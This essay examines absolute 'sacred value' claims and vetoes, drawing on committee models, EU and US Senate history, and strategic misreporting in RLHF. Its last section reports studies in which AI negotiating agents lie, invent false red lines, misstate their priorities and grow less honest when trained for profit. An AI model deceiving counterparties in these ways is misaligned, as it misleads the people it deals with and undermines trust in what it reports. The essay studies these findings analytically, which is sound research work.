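| 3 | 1 | 1 | 201 | 33% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

Each additional claim stops one more road per objector, but that road is less likely to touch a sacred value. The second claim protects a sacred value 26% of the time, and the other four members then forgo 40 units. The other 74% of the time, it stops a road that would have brought a net gain of 35 units. On average, the committee gives up about 138 units for each sacred value the second claim protects, compared with 59 for the first claim and 504 for the third. A committee willing to give up 200 units to protect a sacred value should therefore allow two claims.

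Allowing each party two absolute claims would work better than the hypothetical examiner who misjudged one claimant in five, because only 8% of sincere claims would be refused and false claims would be honoured on only 12% of the ordinary roads. This advantage depends on the 10% figure being right.

If the roads come up for a vote one at a time, the totals stay the same for an objector who would never risk a sacred value to save 5 units. But her false claims will all come near the end of the term, when she has as many claims left as there are votes remaining. A chair should therefore treat a rush of absolute claims in the last month of a term as weak evidence that sacred values are at stake.

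A member who holds nothing sacred will use both claims on the two noisiest roads. The limit gives people a reason to reveal which decisions matter most to them, but it can't show whether one person's strongest objection is stronger than another's.

### People with more sacred values than claims

A frequency of 10% might be an average across people who differ widely. Suppose half the objectors hold nothing sacred and the other half find a sacred value at stake in one road out of five. An allowance of two claims would then leave 32% of the second group with too few, while everyone in the first group would make two false claims. If the county's planned roads all cross one community's ancestral land, that community may need more claims than it is allowed, while people who live elsewhere have claims they don't need.

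A limit on absolute claims helps someone least when their values are absolute on every issue. A woman who considers all old woodland sacred, but may make only two claims, could protect two groves out of ten and would have to abandon the rest. If she refuses to choose because choosing seems a betrayal, she may lose all ten. If she does choose, the committee would wrongly assume that she minded the roads through the other eight less.

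Jackson and Sonnenschein describe a related problem, in which a seller values nearly everything she owns highly but must state low values for some of it to stay within her budget. Their remedy is to let anyone withdraw from the whole procedure after seeing the results, in which case everything stays as it was. In the grove committee this would amount to a veto over all ten roads, and an objector with nothing sacred at stake could use it too. It would be better to protect the most important sites before handing out any claims, for instance by agreeing on a list of groves that no road may enter.

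The committee should also settle the list of decisions in advance. Otherwise the road's supporters could propose two routes they don't want, both through groves that an objector holds sacred, wait until she has used both claims, and then propose the third route. They could also split one road into several sections and call a vote on each.

Compensating people who have lost a vote can encourage insincere voting, though it may seem fair. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, analyse a rule that gives the losers of a first vote more weight than the winners in a second. They point out that a member who favours the first proposal may vote against it to keep her full weight for the next. Similarly, if the committee gave an extra claim to anyone whose claim it had refused, some members would make claims hoping to be refused.

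### "Very important interests" in Europe

Some political bodies limit absolute claims by restricting what they may concern or by requiring support from others, rather than by capping their number. In 1965 France stopped attending meetings of the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers, partly to prevent a planned move to majority voting. The six member states ended the crisis in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise. Under the text reproduced by CVCE (2006), when a majority could decide a matter but "very important interests" of a member were at stake, the ministers would try to find a solution acceptable to everyone within a reasonable time. France added that discussion had to continue until everyone agreed, but the other five did not accept this. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise*, the document neither defined a vital interest nor created a procedure for settling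 disputes about one.

In *Spanning the River*, van Middelaar (2008) writes that governments formally invoked the Compromise perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but he argues that the possibility of a veto affected almost everything. Ministers took nearly all decisions unanimously, even when little was at stake, and one objection could quickly halt a discussion. A British minister told parliament that no one could clearly distinguish formal from tacit uses (Hansard, 1986). A committee that counts only explicit claims could miss most of a veto's effect, because members may drop any proposal that seems likely to provoke one.

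It is less clear how much damage the veto did. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) examines 1,262 directives proposed between 1974 and 1995. The median time from proposal to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 for those proposed in 1978, when the veto was supposedly paralysing the Community. Golub concludes that scholars have greatly overstated the effect of the Compromise. His data show that a body can work fairly quickly under the threat of a veto, but they can't show which proposals officials never made because they expected one, or how far ministers weakened a directive to avoid one.

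Britain invoked the Compromise twice. In July 1978 it objected to fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands, and the ministers did not vote. In May 1982 it tried to stop a vote on farm prices because it was unhappy with its contribution to the Community's budget. Other governments replied that the interest had to relate directly to the subject under discussion (Hansard, 1986), and the Belgian chair went ahead with the vote. Van Middelaar reports that only Denmark and Greece supported Britain, even though France had originally demanded the veto.

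Germany was more successful in June 1985, when it invoked the Compromise to block a 1.8% cut in cereal and rapeseed prices, declaring that a very important national interest was involved (Hansard, 1985). Germany had always opposed the veto in principle, but used it when a farm price was at stake. The requirement that had defeated Britain did not stop Germany, because Germany's objection concerned the prices under discussion. Such a requirement can block a claimant who is using one issue to gain leverage on another, but not one who overstates how much the issue itself matters.

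Majority voting became common after a treaty reform in 1987, and the Council's president had to call a vote whenever a majority of ministers wanted one. According to *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017), the veto survives as an informal understanding among some governments to support one another when a vital interest is at stake. It works only if enough of them join to form a blocking minority. France and Britain supported Spain this way over an air safety directive in 1999. In 2014 British prime minister David Cameron explored using the veto to keep Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the European Commission. French president François Hollande replied that the choice of a president did not determine a country's future, and the attempt failed.

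Even France can now be outvoted on an issue that matters greatly to its farmers. The trade part of the EU's deal with the South American bloc Mercosur went ahead although France, Poland, Ireland, Austria and Hungary voted against the deal and Belgium abstained (Centre for European Reform, 2026). But overriding an objection doesn't always settle the matter. In 2015 ministers outvoted four countries to adopt a compulsory scheme for relocating refugees, and hardly any member state carried it out.

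### The filibuster with and without speeches

In the US Senate, a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end, which is called a filibuster. The vote to end debate is called cloture. For most of the twentieth century, opponents generally had to keep talking, and the two sides wore each other down through long debates and negotiation, according to Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn't Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation*. In the early 1970s, Senate leaders began to move on to other business while a bill was blocked, so its opponents no longer had to keep talking.

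A rule change in March 1975 lowered the threshold for cloture but also made objecting easier, because opponents no longer had to turn up to vote. Before then, cloture needed two-thirds of the senators who voted. Since then it has needed three-fifths of the whole Senate, normally 60 votes (Brookings, 2017), so if only 59 senators vote to end debate, the motion fails even if every opponent stays at home.

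The number of cloture motions is a rough measure of what followed. The figures come from the U.S. Senate's lists for individual Congresses, its *Senate Action on Cloture Motions*, and *get_senate_cloture_votes*, a programming tool that reproduces the official data.

| Years | Cloture motions filed |
|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 7 |
| 1973–74 | 44 |
| 1983–84 | 41 |
| 1993–94 | 80 |
| 2007–08 | 139 |
| 2023–24 | 266 |

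The first jump fits the idea that people object more when objecting takes less effort. But the number then barely changed for a decade, and the largest increases came long after the speeches had stopped, so growing hostility between the parties probably mattered more. The Congressional Research Service also warns against treating cloture motions as a count of filibusters. Leaders sometimes file one when no senator is filibustering, and nobody can count filibusters that are only threatened.

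Recent totals are especially misleading because many cloture motions concern nominations, which have needed only a simple majority since rulings in 2013 and 2017. Senators filed 253 motions between January 2025 and 20 May 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. Of the 39 filed in 2026, 23 concerned nominations, all of which succeeded. Nine of the other 16 failed, seven of them with more senators in favour than against. Motions on one bill, to fund the Department of Homeland Security, failed seven times between 12 February and 26 March, each time with a majority in favour.

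Senators don't have to claim that anything sacred is at stake, so these figures can't show how many exaggerate. They do show how a minority uses a veto that takes little effort and has no limit on its use. Bringing back compulsory speeches would make objecting more tiring, but it would also use up time that the majority needs for other bills, so a determined minority might obstruct more effectively by speaking than by staying silent.

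### Compulsory debate and compulsory allies

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Since April 2022, the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it. The country that cast the veto is invited to explain itself, but the Assembly can't overturn the veto. Permanent members still use it. Russia blocked a resolution condemning its annexation of Ukrainian territory in September 2022, and the United States blocked five resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza between December 2023 and September 2025. The debates may have discouraged some vetoes that would have been hard to defend, but a country that feels strongly enough to vote alone in the Security Council has usually already accepted the embarrassment.

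Northern Ireland's Assembly has tried to make its veto, the petition of concern, harder to use. The petition was meant to protect the unionist and nationalist communities from each other. If 30 members signed one, a proposal needed support from both communities as well as an overall majority. Members submitted 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016. The Democratic Unionist Party held 38 seats during that period, so it could reach 30 signatures alone. In November 2015 it used a petition to block same-sex marriage, even though a narrow majority of the Assembly supported the proposal and the issue did not simply divide unionists from nationalists.

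Under a 2022 law, the signatures must come from at least two parties, and the signatories must confirm the petition after 14 days. The effect of these changes is hard to isolate because the 2017 election had already left every party with fewer than 30 seats in a smaller Assembly, and a boycott kept the Assembly from working normally for two years from February 2022.

### When a condition restrains false claims

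The grove committee's veto could carry any of these conditions. Asking for reasons is the easiest, but an objector who dislikes the noise can always cite the oaks instead. Having to give reasons restrains him only if someone can reject his claim on the basis of those reasons, as the other governments did with Britain's in 1982. Even then, he only needs to find a reason that relates to the subject.

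Co-signers are a better test if they have something to lose by signing. A neighbour who also hates the noise will sign without persuasion or compensation. But one of the four members who would gain 10 units from the road gives up that gain by signing, so the objector has to persuade her that the grove matters more or offer her something in return. Suppose two members face different roads, each of which would leave one of them 5 units worse off and the other 10 better off. They won't trade signatures, because each would give up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 5. Two members who each held a different grove sacred would trade. But a sincere objector whom nobody likes or understands may find no co-signer, so this condition is least suitable for protecting a small or unpopular minority.

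If a claim postpones the road while the committee discusses it, an objector gains some months of quiet even if his false claim fails. He gets no such benefit from a waiting period before the claim takes effect, provided the road's timetable doesn't change. The waiting period won't deter someone who has calculated what he stands to gain, but it may help a person who called the grove priceless in the heat of a meeting and would be glad to let the claim lapse.

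The effect of an override depends on who holds it. If three of the road's four supporters could override the objector, they would do so every time, since each gains 10 units, and the committee would in effect return to majority voting. European governments had a reason to be more careful about overriding one another, because any of them might invoke a vital interest at the next meeting. The grove committee could create a similar incentive by giving the override to members from other districts, who don't gain from this road and may one day need protection from another road.

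## When an AI system learns from or bargains over stated values

When an objector makes an absolute claim in a committee, the other members can ask for reasons or refuse to co-sign. But when an AI system learns from people's stated values, or an AI agent bargains on someone's behalf, such a claim can change the outcome without anyone examining it.

### How comparisons train a model

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a statistical model that estimates how much people like each kind of answer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

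Labellers don't say how strongly they prefer an answer, so the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, estimates this from how consistently they choose it. If answer A is worth *u* more than answer B to a labeller, the probability that they pick A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) under the model. That is 62% for a gap of 0.5, 73% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 4. A labeller can therefore exaggerate a preference for A by picking it every time.

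Suppose the five members of the grove committee train an assistant to give advice about roads, and that 10 units of benefit count as a gap of 1. If everyone is honest, each of the four supporters picks the answer that favours the road 73% of the time, and an objector who would lose 5 units picks it 38% of the time. An assistant that mirrors their pooled choices will recommend the road 66% of the time. If the objector always picks the answer that spares the grove, the figure falls to 58%. But if the supporters also always pick the answer that favours the road, the figure rises to 80%, and the objector is worse off than if everyone had been honest.

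### What one dishonest labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods, including some designed for people with conflicting values, are not strategyproof. A person can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering the comparisons as if they had different preferences.

They describe each answer by its features and give each labeller a weight for every feature. In one example, the first labeller cares only about one feature, say directness, and the second only about another, say caution. Answer A has 50 points of each, while answer B has 75 for directness and none for caution.

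| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the first labeller | 50 | 75 |
| Worth to the second labeller | 50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 100 | 75 |
| Total if the first labeller pretends to dislike caution | 50 | 75 |

A method that adds up the labellers' scores picks A if both are honest. If the first labeller claims to dislike caution as much as they like directness, the method picks B, which that labeller prefers. The labeller has invented an objection to something they don't mind, like a committee member who calls a road a desecration without believing it.

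MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect minorities by choosing whatever is best for the labeller who would be worst off. Like a free veto, it rewards whoever seems to be hurt most, so the same lie works here. Suppose the second labeller now values both features equally, so that A is worth 50 to each labeller and B is worth 75 to the first but 37.5 to the second. The method picks A if both are honest. If the first labeller pretends to dislike caution, A appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method picks B.

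In another example, a labeller falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The labeller gains next to nothing from the lie, while the others lose nearly all their benefit. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the example already assumes infinitely many.

### What a strategyproof method gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of labellers. Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone, for a total of 4.95. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance imply that a strategyproof method can't reliably choose the compromise. It may have to choose one person's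 favourite instead, for a total of about 1.

Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this worst case by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's comparisons. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.)
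2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights, allowing for every set of weights within those margins.
4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

If the method had everyone's exact reported weights, only the sign of each median would matter. As with other medians, a labeller who wants more caution gains nothing by asking for ten times as much.

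In practice the method has to estimate the weights, so it is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, a labeller can gain at most a constant times *κ*√((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons that person makes, *d* is the number of features and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *κ* is larger if the person's comparisons leave some possible systems poorly covered. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit if *κ* stays the same. A labeller can still gain because estimation errors could make a weak preference look like its opposite, so they might overstate it to be safe. The researchers show that such overstatement doesn't weaken their guarantee about the total benefit.

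That guarantee limits the shortfall from the best possible system to the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√*k*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *k* is the number of labellers. The second is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so doubling the number of labellers requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term constant.

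The first term shrinks only if the median and the mean of the labellers' weights converge as the number of labellers grows. That is a reasonable assumption when opinions spread evenly around the average, but sacred values may violate it. If nine labellers in ten have a weight of −1 on protecting groves and the tenth has a weight of 20, the mean is 1.1 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are. The median method would then leave the groves unprotected, even though protecting them brings the larger total benefit.

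### Counting directions instead of strengths

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that people gain nothing by exaggerating if a method counts only which answer each person prefers on each question. They assume that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the value of a system is its average value over the questions it will face. Under these assumptions, any rule that settles each question separately by such votes is strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely.

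Ordinary RLHF becomes a rule of this kind when labellers answer without hesitation and the training questions resemble those the system will later face. It then has the same effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and answering as that person would. The grove assistant that recommends the road 80% of the time is an example, because nobody has any hesitation left to hide. This result is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate how strongly each labeller feels and then combine the estimates.

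Choosing labellers at random again harms people with very strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the possible benefit, and that the worst case is when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly wants the opposite. This is the situation when a few people hold a grove sacred and most others would find a road convenient. The assistant would spare the grove in one answer out of five, whether the objector held it sacred or merely disliked noise.

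They also consider a welfare floor, where the system maximizes total benefit without letting anyone fall below a set level. Mathematically, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below that level. They tested floors on existing data, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Without a floor, some people were worse off than if the system had answered at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced the welfare of others.

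None of those people knew that strong preferences would give them extra weight. Once labellers know this, a floor gives them the same reason to exaggerate as MaxMin-RLHF does, because setting the floor as high as possible leads to the same choice. With these methods, a developer can protect people who report great harm or remove the reward for reporting it falsely, but not both.

### When a labeller reports an absolute prohibition

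No experiment seems to have tested what happens when a labeller follows an absolute rule, such as never choosing an answer that would mean cutting down a grove, but the mathematics of training suggests some problems. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who never makes an exception has an infinite preference, so no finite weight fits their choices exactly. If developers limit the size of the weights, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do in their proofs, the prohibition becomes a very strong preference that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

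The comparisons also can't show whether a prohibition is sincere. Someone with a gap of 4, equal to a loss of 40 units in the grove example, would make the same choice in all 50 comparisons about 40% of the time. Someone who would lose only 5 units can deliberately produce the same record. A labeller with an absolute rule against felling may also find both answers unacceptable, but a form that requires a choice will still record a preference for one of them.

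### Systems that draft group statements

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group might endorse. One language model drafts candidate statements and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants then criticize a draft, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to human mediators' statements.

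*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts tended to give minority views too much weight. That may be welcome when the minority holds a sacred value. It also suggests that an objector could gain influence by writing "no road, at any price" in the critique. Nobody seems to have tested whether participants exaggerate to sway these statements, or whether doing so works. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Someone represented this way might not know that their representative had exaggerated.

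### Whether AI negotiators claim false red lines

A negotiator's red line is a limit they say they won't cross. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five language models bargain over groceries, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Each side had a private price limit, and in some trials one side also knew the other's. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Average ratings ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one bargain, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller gave as its red line a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

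The uninformed agents tended to believe such messages, with credulity averaging 2.25 to 2.69 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Yet the informed agents who sent the misleading messages did worse, and the uninformed agents took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. The uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, often beyond what the other side could accept. The informed agents made softer offers and conceded more, and an agent gains little from claiming a false red line if its next offer crosses it.

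Training can make agents bargain harder. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model purely for profit, with no reward for deception, it got much better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. Agents trained against themselves in both roles closed fewer deals, so the two sides together gained less.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate in scenarios adapted from business school courses, and used another model to count lies, including invented constraints and false statements about an agent's own limits. The second model counted about 40 lies per 100 messages from Gemini 3 Pro, 34 from GPT-5.2 and 11 from Grok 4, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a slightly larger share of the gains, by about 3 percentage points.

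Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single price leaves little for the other side to check. A claim that a grove is beyond price also leaves little to check. They did not report false red lines separately, and the eight models they compared as judges agreed only modestly about what counted as a lie.

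Agents can also misstate their priorities. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a river, and the researchers told one country's agent to deceive. That agent valued irrigation at 5 and hydropower at 1, but it led the other agent to believe that hydropower was its main concern and got the better deal. Counting false statements barely detected the deception because the agent phrased its messages cautiously. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some agents also make up alternatives to a deal without being told to deceive.

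Agents deceive more often when they are allowed to lie, but withholding permission doesn't stop them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in a game about managing shared resources, 44% of the intentions agents announced were dishonest without permission to lie, and 65% were dishonest with it. Permission also increased deception in the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), but didn't help the agents win. Making an agent more honest can cost its user money, though. When researchers in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) adjusted a sales agent's internal activity to make it more honest, it sold less.

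A user whose agent invents a red line may lose a deal they wanted. The other side may also not believe the agent when it states a real sacred value. A platform could reduce both risks by letting agents declare only red lines that their users have approved in writing, though users could still invent red lines themselves.

### Reducing the reward for exaggeration

A developer can cap how much any one person's preferences count. Among a thousand labellers, a cap of 50 units prevents anyone from moving the average by more than 0.1 unit. But hundreds of people who dislike the same road can still exaggerate together, and in a small group the cap can't separate sincere people from pretenders. If the grove assistant adds up units, a cap below 40 prevents any objector from stopping the road, while a higher cap lets an ordinary objector stop it by exaggerating.

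Medians protect against exaggeration better than caps do, but give sacred values no extra weight. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues also needs many comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one, so labellers lose some privacy.

The developer could instead ask about values before any decision depends on them, such as by surveying residents about woodland years before anyone plans a road. Residents would then have little reason to exaggerate, but also little reason to think hard. Lim and Baron's students gave absolute answers more than half the time even though they had nothing to gain. The residents' answers might also be out of date by the time a road is proposed, and may not cover this grove. Once residents learn that such surveys train the system that advises on roads, they have a reason to exaggerate again.

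*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them, for instance by comparing one person's answers with other people's. But a few dollars for honesty won't matter much to someone who expects a false answer to keep a road away from their house. An unusual answer may also come from the one person who holds a grove sacred, so a scheme that only rewarded agreement would pay that person to hide their belief.
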